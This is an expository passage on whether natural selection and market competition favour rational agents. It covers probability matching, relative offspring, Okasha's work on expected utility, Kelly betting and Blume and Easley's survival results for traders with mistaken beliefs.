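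Gannon and Zhang (2020), in *An Evolutionary Justification for Overconfidence*, studied players who may misjudge their chance of winning. The equilibrium in their model is a distribution of confidence levels in which most players are overconfident. Such a mix of types can last when the success of one type depends on how common the others are. Kuhle's model excludes this possibility because an entrepreneur's success does not depend on how many others make the same choice.

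Employers may also have reasons to hire overconfident people that do not depend on spreading out a group's choices. Espitia (2026), in *Confidence and Organizations*, considered a single employee. Suppose a manager dislikes firing people and therefore reacts too weakly to evidence that a subordinate performs badly. If the manager is overconfident and overrates that evidence, they will react more strongly, which may bring the decision closer to what the chief executive wants. Espitia found that an employer prefers an employee with accurate confidence if and only if the employee's private information does not change the expected conflict of interest between them.

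Kuhle's population always includes some agents whose φ is close to P, because its types cover every probability. In *Rational beliefs when the truth is not an option*, Massari and Newton (2026) considered societies in which people follow different models of the world, all of them wrong, and copy those that are more accurate or earn more. Such a society moves towards the models that score best on a weighted combination of accuracy and payoff. A less accurate model can therefore displace a more accurate one if it leads to sufficiently profitable actions.

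## Whether the survivors are irrational

Kuhle called all the surviving types irrational because their members do not maximise their own chance of survival. Every agent in the model has that goal, so the label is right by that standard. But the wider conclusion that competition eliminates rational agents holds only if any rational agent would have this goal. Selection favours types that increase their share of the population, and an agent who cared about its own share of the next generation would have a reason not to follow the crowd.

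### Agents who maximise relative offspring

In Brennan and Lo's version of the two-technology model, a successful agent leaves three offspring and an unsuccessful one leaves none. Suppose a fraction x of a large population chooses A. When A succeeds, the population averages 3x offspring per agent, so an agent who chose A has 1/x times the average. When B succeeds, an agent who chose B has 1/(1 − x) times the average. This ratio is the agent's relative offspring. Since A succeeds with probability P, its expected value is

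from choosing A: P/x

from choosing B: (1 − P)/(1 − x)

The three offspring cancel out, so the same formulas apply to Kuhle's model if we count survivors instead of offspring. The table gives the values for P = 0.6.

| Share choosing A | Expected relative offspring from A | Expected relative offspring from B |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.61 | 40 |
| 90% | 0.67 | 4 |
| 60% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 0.8 |

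If 90 per cent of agents choose A, the few who choose B usually leave no offspring, but when B succeeds they are the parents of the entire next generation. A and B give the same expected relative offspring only when the share of agents choosing A (x) equals the probability that A succeeds (P). At any other split, some agents could do better by switching. When P is 0.6, agents who each maximise their expected relative offspring therefore divide 60 to 40, as the probability-matching type does, and none of them has made an error.

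The two rules agree in general, not just in this example. Let r* be the factor by which the fastest-growing population multiplies in a given state, and suppose a small share ε of its members switch to a behaviour that multiplies by r instead. The log growth rate becomes

E ln((1 − ε) × r* + ε × r)

At ε = 0, the slope of this expression is E(r/r*) − 1. If agents can mix the available actions in any proportion and the population already grows as fast as possible, the slope cannot be positive, so no alternative behaviour has expected relative offspring above one. An individual therefore cannot raise its expected relative offspring by departing from the behaviour that maximises the type's long-run growth.

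### Grafen's maximising individual

Biologists often explain a trait by treating the organism as if it were trying to maximise something. In *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*, the biologist Alan Grafen (1999) argued that this approach works even in changing environments. Many biologists had thought it failed there, because selection maximises the long-run growth rate, which belongs to a genotype and not to any individual. Grafen pointed out that three papers from 1995, including McNamara's, already contained the mathematics needed to treat the individual as a maximiser. The individual maximises its expected contribution to distant generations, as long as we treat the total contribution of the whole species as fixed. One offspring in a population of ten is a tenth of that total, while a thousand offspring in a population of a million are only a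 thousandth.

Cooper and Kaplan had regarded their coin-flipping organisms as altruists, because those with the less promising trait seem to give up some of their own success for their relatives. Grafen argued that they give up nothing. At the 60/40 split, agents who choose A and agents who choose B can both expect exactly the average number of offspring. Those who choose A succeed 60 per cent of the time and then have 1.67 times the average, while those who choose B succeed 40 per cent of the time and then have 2.5 times the average.

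Grafen also denied that individuals gain anything by bet-hedging. In his example, generations are wet or dry with equal probability, and each mother divides her effort between offspring that survive only in wet conditions and offspring that survive only in dry ones. An equal division is best. Suppose mothers of another type each toss a coin and put 70 per cent of their effort into one kind or the other depending on the result. Each has a variable number of surviving offspring, whereas a mother who divides equally always has the same number. Yet in a large population both types grow equally fast, because the separate coin tosses average out. Variation in a type's total number of offspring does slow its growth, but Grafen observed that "this body of individuals does not make decisions".

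Grafen's individuals need to know much more than Kuhle's maximisers, who only have to know which technology is more reliable. To compare P/x with (1 − P)/(1 − x), an agent must also know what share of the population chooses A. If everyone chooses at once, each agent has to predict the choices of others who are trying to predict its own. The agents can solve this problem by each choosing A with probability P, but once the others do so, an agent does equally well with A, B or any mixture of the two. Maximising relative offspring therefore gives it no reason to prefer those exact probabilities.

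Some institutions supply the missing information. If the winners at a racecourse divide the whole pool of stakes, and a fraction x of the money is on horse A, each pound on A pays 1/x pounds if A wins. Its expected payout is P/x pounds, where P is A's chance of winning. Bettors who only want to make money, and who can see the odds as they change, will move their bets away from a horse that is too popular for its chances. They respond to what others do without caring what share anyone ends up with. Kuhle's entrepreneurs receive no such signal, because their payoffs do not depend on how many of them make the same choice.

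### Why matching violates the independence axiom

Expected utility theory is based on several axioms, or conditions on an agent's preferences. Under the independence axiom, for example, someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer "tea if a coin lands heads, water if tails" to "coffee if heads, water if tails". The chance of water is the same in both cases, so it should not affect the choice.

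Suppose an agent cares only about its own survival, and therefore prefers A to B when P is 0.6. Before choosing, it rolls a ten-sided die. It will choose A on a roll of 1 to 6, and has to decide in advance what to do on a roll of 7 to 10. Since it prefers A to B, independence requires it to choose A on those rolls too. An agent that follows the matching rule chooses B on them instead, which lowers its chance of survival from 60 to 52 per cent. An agent that preferred B to A would also violate independence by matching, because it should choose B on every roll.

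The violation disappears if we treat the whole type as a single decision-maker. The type can randomise in two ways, and each member has a 52 per cent chance of success under either. If all members follow one roll of the die, the type triples with probability 0.52 and otherwise dies out. If they all roll their own dice, 60 per cent choose A and 40 per cent choose B, so the type grows by a factor of 1.8 or 1.2. For the type, only the shared roll is a gamble between "everyone chooses A" and "everyone chooses B". Separate rolls give it a third option, a fixed division of its members, and preferring that to both of the others is consistent with independence. The type ranks its options as an expected-utility maximiser would if its utility were the logarithm of its growth factor.

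The same effect occurs with only two agents. A forum post, *Agents which are EU-maximizing as a group are not EU-maximizing individually*, describes two traders who independently apply the same rule, pool their returns and want the highest expected logarithm of their joint wealth. The pair maximises expected utility, but each trader's choices violate the independence axiom, because the value of a gamble depends on how the partner's gamble might turn out. As more traders join the pool, each one's risk matters less, and in the limit they all maximise their expected returns.

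Shared risk does not always lead to such violations. In the continuous-time model of *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, selection favors agents who evaluate ordinary changes in birth and death rates by expected utility.

### Okasha on evolution and expected utility

*How evolutionary biology challenges the classical theory of rational choice* (1989) had already argued that the fittest behaviour does not always obey standard decision theory. The philosopher Samir Okasha later examined the question and found that the answer depends on how one describes the outcomes of a choice.

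*Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk* (Okasha 2011) starts with the cases where all risk is private or all risk is shared. Selection favours agents who maximise expected utility in both cases, but their utility equals their number of offspring when risk is private and the logarithm of that number when it is shared. When some risks are private and others shared, no utility function that depends only on an agent's own number of offspring describes the agents that selection favours.

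One of Okasha's gambles yields one or nine offspring with equal probability. Suppose the alternative is a certain four. If everyone shares a single draw, a type that gambles grows only as fast as it would with a steady three offspring each, so selection favours the safe option. If everyone has a separate draw, the gamble is as good as a steady five, so selection favours gambling. An agent who considers only its own prospects faces the same odds in both cases, so it has no reason to choose differently. The matching rule combines both kinds of risk, because the environment is a shared risk and each agent's randomising adds a private one.

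Okasha compared this with an old objection to expected utility theory by the economist Maurice Allais. The theory represents caution by a utility function in which each extra unit adds less utility than the one before. Allais thought a person might also dislike risk as such. Okasha found that both reasons for caution have counterparts in biology. Each extra unit of food may produce fewer additional offspring than the one before, so a variable food supply produces fewer offspring on average than a steady one. But even if offspring rise in proportion to food, a type whose numbers vary from generation to generation grows more slowly. Okasha therefore thought evolution had more in common with the alternatives to expected utility theory, which weight outcomes by something other than their probabilities.

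McNamara had calculated these weights. Each is the state's true probability divided by the population's average number of offspring in that state, rescaled so that the weights add up to one. In a matching population with P = 0.6, the average is 1.8 when A succeeds and 1.2 when B does. Since 0.6 ÷ 1.8 equals 0.4 ÷ 1.2, the two states have equal weights. A member of this population therefore behaves like someone who wants as many offspring as possible and believes that A and B are equally likely to succeed.

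In this example the weights are equal for any P, even if B succeeds only once in a hundred generations. An economist who assumed that the agents wanted offspring would conclude that their beliefs were very inaccurate, while one who assumed that they wanted relative offspring would conclude that their beliefs were correct. Their choices fit both descriptions, so we can't tell whether the survivors are rational without knowing what they want, even under the strictest standard of rationality, which requires correct beliefs.

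Curry (2001), in *Decision making under uncertainty and the evolution of interdependent preferences*, used this kind of redescription to argue that selection can make people care about how others are doing. Okasha explained that Curry's result only appears to conflict with Robson's. Robson defined the outcomes of a gamble as numbers of offspring, and the choices that selection favours then violate expected utility theory. The same choices obey the theory when outcomes are defined relative to the population average, as Curry defined them.

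Okasha doubted that evolution could often produce the preferences that Curry described. People do care about their relatives, so it need not be irrational to cooperate with a brother in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other. Caring about how many offspring one has compared with others is much harder, because it requires keeping track of the entire population. Okasha thought this was "probably outright impossible for most organisms". Evolution might be able to produce only creatures that care about food, sex and their own offspring, and Okasha expected such creatures to violate expected utility theory.

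Okasha returned to the problem in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). According to Jonathan Birch's review, Okasha argued that most supposed examples of evolved irrationality disappear when the agent's options or goals are better described, but that choices between shared and private risks are a real exception. Okasha showed that selection could even produce the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices in which adding the same payoff to two lotteries reverses a person's preference between them. Birch wrote that no utility function can make the preferences in these exceptional cases rational. By Okasha's earlier argument, though, this is true only if utility depends only on the agent's own offspring.

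An organism might need only a rough guide to which risks are shared. Birch cites a suggestion by Robson and Samuelson that people judge this by how much control they have over a risk. We worry more about epidemics and air accidents than about our driving or diet, perhaps because risks beyond our control more often strike many people at once. People could use such a guide to avoid shared risks without knowing what anyone else was doing, but Kuhle's entrepreneurs could not use it to work out what proportion of them should choose B.

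### Is this group selection?

Kuhle thought the model supported group selection, whereas Zhang and colleagues attributed the same result to ordinary selection under correlated risk. Zhang and colleagues also cite an argument by Jin Yoshimura and Vincent Jansen that spreading risk is a form of kin selection, in which a trait spreads through its effects on relatives, even if they never interact.

Birch suggested that the conflict is between an organism and its genes. He compared a gene to an investor with shares in several companies, all in a country that may be heading for disaster. The investor persuades the companies to move abroad. Moving is costly and risky for each company, but it means they will no longer all fail at once. Likewise, a gene with many carriers spreads faster if they exchange a shared risk for separate ones, even if each carrier has fewer offspring on average. Birch called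 talk of what genes want a fiction that helps us picture how they become more or less common.

All these interpretations predict the same winners, but they differ over what counts as success for an individual, and so over whether an agent who chooses B makes a sacrifice. The agent does make one if success means its chance of survival, since it accepts 40 per cent instead of 60. But it loses nothing in expected relative offspring if the population is already divided 60 to 40.

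Altruism is a poor description of what the agent does, whichever measure we use. Birch describes a Brazilian ant, *Forelius pusillus*, whose workers seal the nest from the outside each evening and die in the cold. Each of these workers makes the ants in the nest safer by staying outside, but if an entrepreneur in Kuhle's model switched from B to A, nobody else's chance of survival would change. The types also don't compete as groups, so Zhang and colleagues' interpretation fits the model better than Kuhle's.

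### Whose goal is it?

An economist who adopts relative offspring as the goal chooses that goal after finding out what selection favours. If economists can do this whenever a type that seems irrational survives, "competition favours rational agents" becomes true by definition, and we learn nothing from it about how the survivors behave.

Grafen's standard is less empty, because it does not count every survivor as rational. Suppose P is 0.99 and 999 agents in every thousand choose A. Those 999 may survive for many periods, but by Grafen's standard they are choosing badly, because one who switched to B would have about ten times the expected relative offspring. The claim that selection produces maximisers can also turn out to be false. Wilson reports, in another review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, that Okasha found no general theoretical guarantee that selection maximises fitness, and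 concluded that biologists must support the claim with evidence.

The charge of circularity is stronger against the further claim that agents actually want a larger share of the next generation, because that claim needs evidence other than the behaviour it is meant to explain. Sterelny, in *From fitness to utility*, discusses a comparable change by the economist Herbert Gintis, who keeps the assumption that people maximise utility but drops the assumption that they are selfish. Gintis had an independent reason for the change, a theory of how genes and culture together reshaped human psychology. Curry's account could also be tested independently, by checking whether people care about what others have when no risk is involved.

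Even if evolution gave us some such desire, we would still have to ask whether it is the right standard for judging our choices. The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby come close to saying that it is. In *Adaptationism* (2021), they argue that nothing justifies measuring human rationality by methods that mathematicians, economists and philosophers developed for modern purposes such as producing scientific knowledge. Cooper considered whether decision theory might reduce entirely to biology.

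Two other psychologists, Keith Stanovich and Richard West, distinguish evolutionary rationality, which serves the spread of one's genes, from normative rationality, which serves one's own goals (discussed in Over and Evans, 2001, *Rational distinctions and adaptations*). By this distinction, Kuhle's maximisers are normatively rational, given that they want to live, but evolutionarily irrational, and the types that match probabilities are the reverse. Evolution may explain why a person has a desire, but it does not follow that someone without the desire has made a mistake. For example, many people choose to have no children, and the fact that they will leave no descendants does not show that they are irrational.

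In Kuhle's example of the two ferries, the rational choice depends on the passenger's goal. Suppose again that the sound ferry sinks on 1 per cent of crossings and the leaking one on 20 per cent, independently. A passenger who wants to live should board the sound ferry whatever the other passengers do, because crowding does not make a ferry more likely to sink. Learning about Kuhle's argument should not change the passenger's mind, since drowning would still be twenty times as likely on the leaking ferry.

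If passengers instead wanted the largest expected share of the survivors, a few of them would take the leaking ferry. The sound ferry alone arrives on 19.8 per cent of crossings, and the leaking ferry alone on 0.8 per cent. On the other crossings, both arrive or both sink, and neither choice gives an advantage. The passengers would therefore divide in the ratio 19.8 to 0.8, so about 96 per cent would take the sound ferry and 4 per cent the leaking one.

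Some people have goals beyond their own survival, though it is hard to imagine a passenger who wants a large share of the survivors. Suppose two sisters are the last people who speak their family's language, and they care most that at least one of them lives to teach it. The probability that at least one arrives is 99 per cent if both take the sound ferry, and 99.8 per cent if one takes the leaking ferry instead. Splitting up is then rational, although it reduces the expected number of survivors from 1.98 to 1.79, and the sister on the leaking ferry accepts a much greater danger than she would if she cared only about herself.

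Kuhle's coin-tossers have no such purpose. They want to live, and some of them board the leaking ferry because they cannot tell which boat is safer. Given that goal, boarding it is a mistake, even though their type outlasts the maximisers because some members make that mistake.

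## When markets select for accurate beliefs

In Kuhle's model, each entrepreneur stakes everything on one technology, which pays the same however many people use it. In an asset market, by contrast, traders can split their wealth between bets on both states, and a bet that few others want is cheap. In such a market, rational agents need not die out, and those with correct beliefs can end up with all the wealth.

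### Blume and Easley's two-state economy

Blume and Easley's leading example is the simplest model of this kind, an economy with two states. In each period, state A occurs with probability ρ and state B with probability 1 − ρ, regardless of what happened before. Traders buy Arrow securities, each of which pays one unit if a named state occurs and nothing otherwise. Markets are complete, meaning that there is a security for each state in every period, so traders can bet on or insure against anything that can happen.

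Trader i always believes that A has probability ρᵢ. All traders have logarithmic utility and the same discount factor β, a number slightly below one that measures how much they value consumption next period compared with consumption now. Trader i therefore consumes a share 1 − β of their wealth each period and invests the rest, putting a fraction ρᵢ of it on A and 1 − ρᵢ on B.

As at the racecourse, the holders of the winning securities divide the whole pool. The price of A is therefore the fraction of all invested money that goes into A:

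price of A = r₁ρ₁ + r₂ρ₂ + …

where rᵢ is trader i's share of total wealth. In other words, the price is the average belief, weighted by wealth. After each period the shares change as follows:

if A occurs: new share = old share × ρᵢ ÷ price of A

if B occurs: new share = old share × (1 − ρᵢ) ÷ price of B

Suppose ρ is 0.6 and there are two equally rich traders, one who believes it is 0.6 and one who believes it is 0.8. The price of A is then 0.7. If A occurs, the accurate trader's share of wealth falls from 50 to 43 per cent, and if B occurs, it rises to 67 per cent. The accurate trader loses wealth share in most periods but gains more in the others, because B securities are too cheap. In a typical run of 50 periods, with 30 As and 20 Bs, the accurate trader's share rises to more than 99 per cent.

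The wealth shares follow Bayes's rule for revising probabilities, as the shares of types do in Kuhle's model. A statistician who thought that the chance of A was either 0.6 or 0.8, with equal probability, would lower the probability that it was 0.6 from 50 to 43 per cent after seeing an A. The price of A always equals the probability that this statistician would give to another A, so Blume and Easley describe the market as a Bayesian learner. The economist Thomas Norman points out that consumption shares in such economies follow the replicator dynamics, the standard equation of evolutionary game theory, in which a type's share grows when the type does better than average.

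If exactly one trader has correct beliefs, that trader's share of wealth approaches 100 per cent and the price approaches ρ. If nobody does, the winner is the trader whose belief has the lowest relative entropy, a measure of its distance from the truth:

relative entropy = ρ × ln(ρ ÷ ρᵢ) + (1 − ρ) × ln((1 − ρ) ÷ (1 − ρᵢ))

It is zero when ρᵢ equals ρ and positive otherwise. With ρ = 0.6, it is 0.005 for a belief of 0.55, 0.020 for 0.5 and 0.023 for 0.7.

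Selection can make prices less accurate. Suppose there are only two traders, equally rich, who put the probability of A at 0.5 and 0.7. Their errors cancel, so the first price of A is exactly right at 0.6. But 0.5 is slightly closer to the truth by relative entropy, so the trader who believes it eventually holds nearly all the wealth and the price settles at 0.5. Luck matters more than this small difference in accuracy for tens of thousands of periods, and meanwhile the price swings between 0.5 and 0.7 as one trader or the other gets ahead.

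*The Market Organism*, a conference draft by Blume and Easley (2006), distinguishes markets that "balance" different beliefs from markets that "select" among them. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes the same distinction, and argues that when the most accurate trader takes over, prices lose any accuracy they had gained from opposite errors cancelling out.

### Kelly and Breiman on repeated bets

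Traders with logarithmic utility prefer to bet in proportion to their beliefs. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) showed that a gambler who cares only about the long-run growth of wealth should do the same.

Kelly imagined a gambler with an unreliable private wire that reports the results of baseball games while bookmakers are still taking bets at even odds. Suppose the wire is right 60 per cent of the time. Betting everything on every game maximises the gambler's expected wealth, which grows by 20 per cent a game. But the gambler goes broke the first time the wire is wrong, just as Kuhle's maximisers die out the first time state 1 occurs.

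Now suppose the gambler bets only a fraction ℓ of the money each time. The log growth rate is

0.6 × ln(1 + ℓ) + 0.4 × ln(1 − ℓ)

which is highest at ℓ = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The gambler's money then typically grows by about 2 per cent a game. At even odds, betting 20 per cent on the reported winner and keeping 80 per cent has the same effect as betting 60 per cent on that team and 40 per cent on the other. Either way, the money multiplies by 1.2 or 0.8.

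Kelly found that dividing the money in proportion to the probabilities is best at any odds, as long as the bookmaker takes no cut. The odds don't matter because the logarithm of a winning bet's payout is the logarithm of the fraction staked plus the logarithm of the odds, and the gambler controls only the fraction staked. If the bookmaker takes a cut, the gambler may do better to hold some money back, and how much depends on the odds.

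None of this requires the gambler to have logarithmic utility. Kelly used logarithms only because reinvested winnings multiply, and that reason disappears if the gambler cannot reinvest. In Kelly's example, the gambler's wife allows a bet of one dollar a week but no reinvestment of the winnings. The gambler should then put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected payout, and will eventually get ahead of anyone who divides the dollar differently.

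Kelly compared the rule only with others that always stake the same fractions. The mathematician Leo Breiman (1961), in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, extended the comparison to strategies that change with time and past results. He considered strategies that never risk the gambler's whole fortune. If such a strategy's expected log growth falls short of the best possible by amounts that add up to infinity over time, the ratio of the Kelly gambler's fortune to the other gambler's grows without limit. Breiman also showed that, for a distant enough target, practically no strategy can be expected to reach it sooner than Kelly's.

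These results concern the long run. Someone who must double their money on a single toss has to bet all of it, and Breiman worked out how to maximise the chance of reaching a target within a fixed number of bets. Breiman also reported Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage's finding that if a gambler always bets the same fraction of their money, and that fraction is above a critical level, the money shrinks towards nothing even though every bet is favourable. With a 60 per cent chance of winning at even odds, the critical fraction is about 39 per cent.

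Kelly's rule is probability matching within a single portfolio. In Kuhle's model, a type that matches probabilities needs many members to cover both states. A Kelly bettor puts money on both states, so even a single bettor can survive any sequence of them.

### A rational trader can bet the wrong amounts

In a market, unlike Kelly's betting shop, the traders' own bets determine the odds. Blume and Easley studied selection under these conditions in a 1992 paper, *Evolution and Market Behavior*. They treated each trader as a pair of rules, one for how much wealth to save and one for how to divide the savings between Arrow securities. The rules might come from maximising utility or from habit. If a trader saves a share δ of their wealth and puts a fraction α of the savings on the state that occurs, the trader's wealth multiplies by

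δ × α ÷ price

Everyone faces the same prices, so two traders' relative growth depends only on δ and α. In Blume and Easley's later summary, if only one trader uses a rule with the highest expected growth of wealth share, that trader eventually owns everything. No rule can do better than saving at the highest rate in the market and dividing the savings according to the true probabilities. A trader with logarithmic utility, correct beliefs and enough patience follows this rule.

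Other rational traders may not. If traders have correct beliefs but a different attitude to risk, they divide their savings differently and can lose to traders who are wrong about the odds. Let γ again measure aversion to proportional risks, with γ = 1 for logarithmic utility. At fixed even odds, a trader who believes that A has probability ρᵢ puts this fraction of savings on A:

α = ρᵢ^(1/γ) ÷ (ρᵢ^(1/γ) + (1 − ρᵢ)^(1/γ))

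The table compares four traders who all save the same share of their wealth, when the true probability of A is 0.6. The growth figures are for savings.

| Belief about A | γ | Fraction on A | Average growth per period | Typical growth per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (correct) | 1 | 0.600 | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.6 (correct) | 0.5 | 0.692 | 7.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0.550 | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.599 | 4.0% | 2.0% |

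The correct trader with γ = 0.5 bets 0.692 on A to get a higher average return. The logarithmic trader who wrongly believes A's probability is 0.55 bets too little on A, but is closer to the bet that maximizes log growth. The mistaken trader's log growth rate is therefore higher by 0.014 a period, which over a typical 500 periods multiplies the ratio of the mistaken trader's wealth to the correct trader's by about 1,090. In about one history in seven, the correct trader is still ahead after 500 periods through luck.

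The last trader in the table has both the wrong belief and the bold attitude to risk, and the two almost cancel out, so this trader bets nearly the same amount as a Kelly bettor who knows the odds. De Long and colleagues suggested that noise traders survive in this way, when their misperceptions happen to move them closer to the portfolio of a logarithmic investor (quoted in Dindo, 2017, *Survival in Speculative Markets*).

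The example depends on fixed odds. Suppose the correct trader with γ = 0.5 and the mistaken logarithmic trader are the only two in a market, still save at the same rate, and trade a total supply of goods that is equal in both states. The price of A then lies between 0.55 and 0.6, so A is a less attractive bet than at even odds. The correct trader now puts at most 0.648 on A. Even 0.648 is slightly better than the mistaken trader's 0.55 by relative entropy, so the correct trader eventually takes over.

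With γ = 0.4, the correct trader would be bolder, and the winner would depend on who got ahead early. When the mistaken trader has nearly all the wealth, the price is close to 0.55 and the correct trader still bets too much on A. When the correct trader has nearly all of it, the price is close to 0.6, and even a bold trader then has no reason to bet more than 0.6 on A. This is why, as Dindo explains, a trader with correct beliefs who saves as much as the others always has some chance of taking over if the total supply of goods is constant. In Blume and Easley's 1992 model, such a trader can be certain to vanish only if the total supply varies between states.

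### When traders choose how much to save

All of these comparisons hold saving rates equal. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions*, let traders choose how much to save in an economy where all goods come from assets that pay dividends. Among traders with the same discount factor, Sandroni found that those who make accurate predictions prosper most and drive out the rest. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich*, proved a more general theorem for any economy with complete markets in which total consumption stays between a fixed floor and a fixed ceiling. If all traders have the same discount factor, only those with the most accurate beliefs can survive, whatever their attitudes to risk.

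Blume and Easley explain the theorem in terms of what traders are willing to sell. A trader who is sure that A has an 80 per cent chance of occurring each period is also sure that A will occur in 80 per cent of periods in the long run. That trader will give up all consumption in histories where the share of As settles at 60 per cent, in exchange for more consumption in histories where it settles at 80 per cent. A trader who knows that the true chance is 60 per cent will gladly take the other side of the exchange. The share does settle at 60 per cent, so only the trader with accurate beliefs has consumption in the history that actually happens.

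The proof compares what two traders consume after the same history. Let h be a history of t periods in which A occurs n times, so that trader i gives it the probability

pᵢ(h) = ρᵢⁿ × (1 − ρᵢ)ᵗ⁻ⁿ

Let π(h) be the price, paid at the start, of one unit of consumption after h. Each trader buys consumption in every history until a little more money would do equally good in any of them. If uᵢ′(cᵢ) is trader i's marginal utility, the value of a little more consumption when the trader already has cᵢ, this means that

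βᵢᵗ × pᵢ(h) × uᵢ′(cᵢ) = λᵢ × π(h)

where λᵢ is a constant for each trader. Dividing trader 2's condition by trader 1's removes the price:

u₂′(c₂) ÷ u₁′(c₁) = constant × (β₁ ÷ β₂)ᵗ × p₁(h) ÷ p₂(h)

Now take logarithms and divide by t. By the law of large numbers, the share of As approaches ρ, so

(1/t) × ln(u₂′(c₂) ÷ u₁′(c₁)) → s₁ − s₂

where

sᵢ = ln βᵢ − relative entropy of trader i's beliefs

Blume and Easley call sᵢ the survival index. If trader 1 has the higher index, the ratio of trader 2's marginal utility to trader 1's grows without limit. Total consumption in the economy has a ceiling, so u₁′ cannot approach zero. Trader 2's marginal utility must therefore grow without limit, which happens only if trader 2 vanishes, meaning that their consumption falls towards zero.

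A trader's attitude to risk does not enter the index, but it affects how quickly the trader vanishes. In the earlier example with equal discount factors, the correct trader has γ = 0.5, while the mistaken trader has logarithmic utility (γ = 1) and believes the probability is 0.55. The correct trader's index is higher by 0.0051. Once the correct trader consumes nearly everything, the mistaken trader's consumption typically halves every 136 periods. If the mistaken trader had γ = 2, it would halve every 272 periods. With yearly trading, an error of five percentage points could persist for centuries.

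Patience can make up for a wrong belief. If the correct trader's discount factor is 0.95, the mistaken trader has the higher index with any discount factor above 0.955. The correct trader then vanishes, and the price of A settles at 0.55 if total consumption is the same in every state.

The theorem also makes strong assumptions about trade. In the model every trader receives some income in every period, so traders who vanish must have promised nearly all their future income to others, and must keep those promises. Dindo notes that traders must also either trade infinitely many assets at the start or correctly foresee prices after every possible history, even if they are wrong about the odds.

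### Why chosen saving changes the result

A bold trader with correct beliefs can lose when everyone saves at the same rate, but not under the later theorem. Dindo traced the difference to how saving responds to uncertainty. As an example, we can now let the two traders in the table with γ = 0.5 choose their saving, with a discount factor of 0.95.

| | Correct trader (0.6) | Mistaken trader (0.55) |
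|---|---|---|
| Fraction of savings on A | 0.692 | 0.599 |
| Typical growth of savings per period | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| Share of wealth saved | 93.9% | 91.2% |
| Typical change in wealth per period | −6.0% | −7.0% |

Both fortunes shrink, because even odds don't pay enough to replace what these traders consume. But the correct trader's fortune shrinks more slowly, despite the worse portfolio. A trader with γ below one saves more when the available bets look better. They look better to the correct trader, who sees a larger gap between the odds and the probabilities, and the extra saving outweighs the losses from betting too boldly.

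The formula for saving at even odds shows why the two effects fit together:

share of wealth saved = 2^((1−γ)/γ) × β^(1/γ) × (ρᵢ^(1/γ) + (1 − ρᵢ)^(1/γ))

The last bracket is also the denominator in the formula for the fraction on A, so it cancels when we multiply the two formulas to find how much of a trader's wealth goes on A. This leaves ρᵢ^(1/γ) times a constant. The ratio of the two traders' wealth is therefore multiplied by (0.6 ÷ 0.55)^(1/γ) if A occurs and by (0.4 ÷ 0.45)^(1/γ) if B occurs. These are the factors for two logarithmic traders raised to the power 1/γ, so changing γ affects how fast the correct trader pulls ahead but not which trader wins.

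With γ above one, a trader with correct beliefs bets too little on A instead of too much. If γ is 2, this trader bets only 0.55 on A, while one who wrongly puts A's probability at 0.692 bets the ideal 0.6. But traders this cautious save less when bets look better, so the overconfident trader, who thinks the bets are better than they are, saves too little and loses.

When traders have different values of γ, prices also have to adjust. In an economy with bounded consumption, the interest rate settles at a level where a trader who owns nearly everything neither gains nor loses wealth in the long run, and traders with a lower survival index lose wealth. Dindo found that this adjustment exactly offsets the differences in γ only because γ alone determines both how much risk these traders take and how willing they are to postpone consumption. The offset can fail for traders whose attitudes to risk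 and to time are separate.

### Which of Kuhle's premises fail

Kuhle assumes that agents cannot hedge and that the payoff from an action does not depend on how many choose it. Neither assumption holds in these markets. Kuhle's maximisers correspond to traders who bet everything on A and lose it all when B occurs. Traders in Blume and Easley's model never do this, because they consider every state possible and would pay almost any price to avoid having nothing to consume.

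Prices also protect traders who all think alike. Suppose all traders in the two-state economy know that ρ is 0.6 and bet accordingly. The price of A is then 0.6, so each trader's wealth share is multiplied by 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1 if A occurs and by 0.4 ÷ 0.4 = 1 if B does. They all make the same choice and face a shared risk, but nobody's wealth share changes. If they all moved their money to A, B securities would become almost free, and anyone who bought a few would own nearly everything the next time B occurred.

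This protection works only because there is always something to share. The theorem assumes that total consumption never falls below a fixed floor, which rules out disasters that destroy everything at once. In Kuhle's model, a group of only A users produces nothing in state 1, so no contract among them could save anyone, and they would need to trade with someone who had used B.

Elimination also works differently in markets. Kuhle's entrepreneurs starve after one mistake, while a trader's wealth and consumption can approach zero without ever reaching it. Blume and Easley's theorem therefore holds for a finite number of traders and does not require a continuum.

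### How markets rank traders who learn

Besides traders with fixed beliefs, Blume and Easley considered Bayesian learners, who start with a range of possible models of the world and revise the probability of each as they observe events. If the range includes the true model, their forecasts approach the truth, so learners with equal discount factors have the same long-run survival index. Some still vanish because they learn more slowly than others.

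Suppose two logarithmic traders are equally patient and start with equal wealth. The first knows that ρ is 0.6, while the second initially thinks that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After 100 periods with 60 As, the first has about 8 times as much wealth as the second, and after 10,000 periods with 6,000 As, about 81 times as much. By then the second trader's forecasts are almost perfect, but the ratio keeps growing, roughly in proportion to the square root of time.

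The same happens between learners who have different numbers of parameters to estimate. Blume and Easley use a result from statistics that measures how far a learner's probability for the observed history falls behind the true one. For a learner with d parameters, the logarithm of the ratio between them grows like

(d/2) × ln t

Suppose there are three states, A, B and C, and B and C are equally likely. One trader knows this and only has to estimate the probability of A. A second trader doesn't, and has to estimate the probabilities of A and B separately, which together determine that of C. In the long run, the ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's grows like the square root of the number of periods, so it becomes about ten times as large when the number of periods increases a hundredfold. The second trader's share of their combined wealth therefore shrinks toward zero, even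 though both traders apply Bayes's rule correctly and learn the true probabilities.

The simpler learner wins because its assumption is correct, and would lose if the assumption were wrong. Suppose the true probabilities of A, B and C are 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15. A trader who assumes that B and C are equally likely will settle on 0.2 for each and fall behind by about 1.3 per cent a period. That loss compounds, so it soon outweighs the advantage of having less to learn.

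## When traders with wrong beliefs survive

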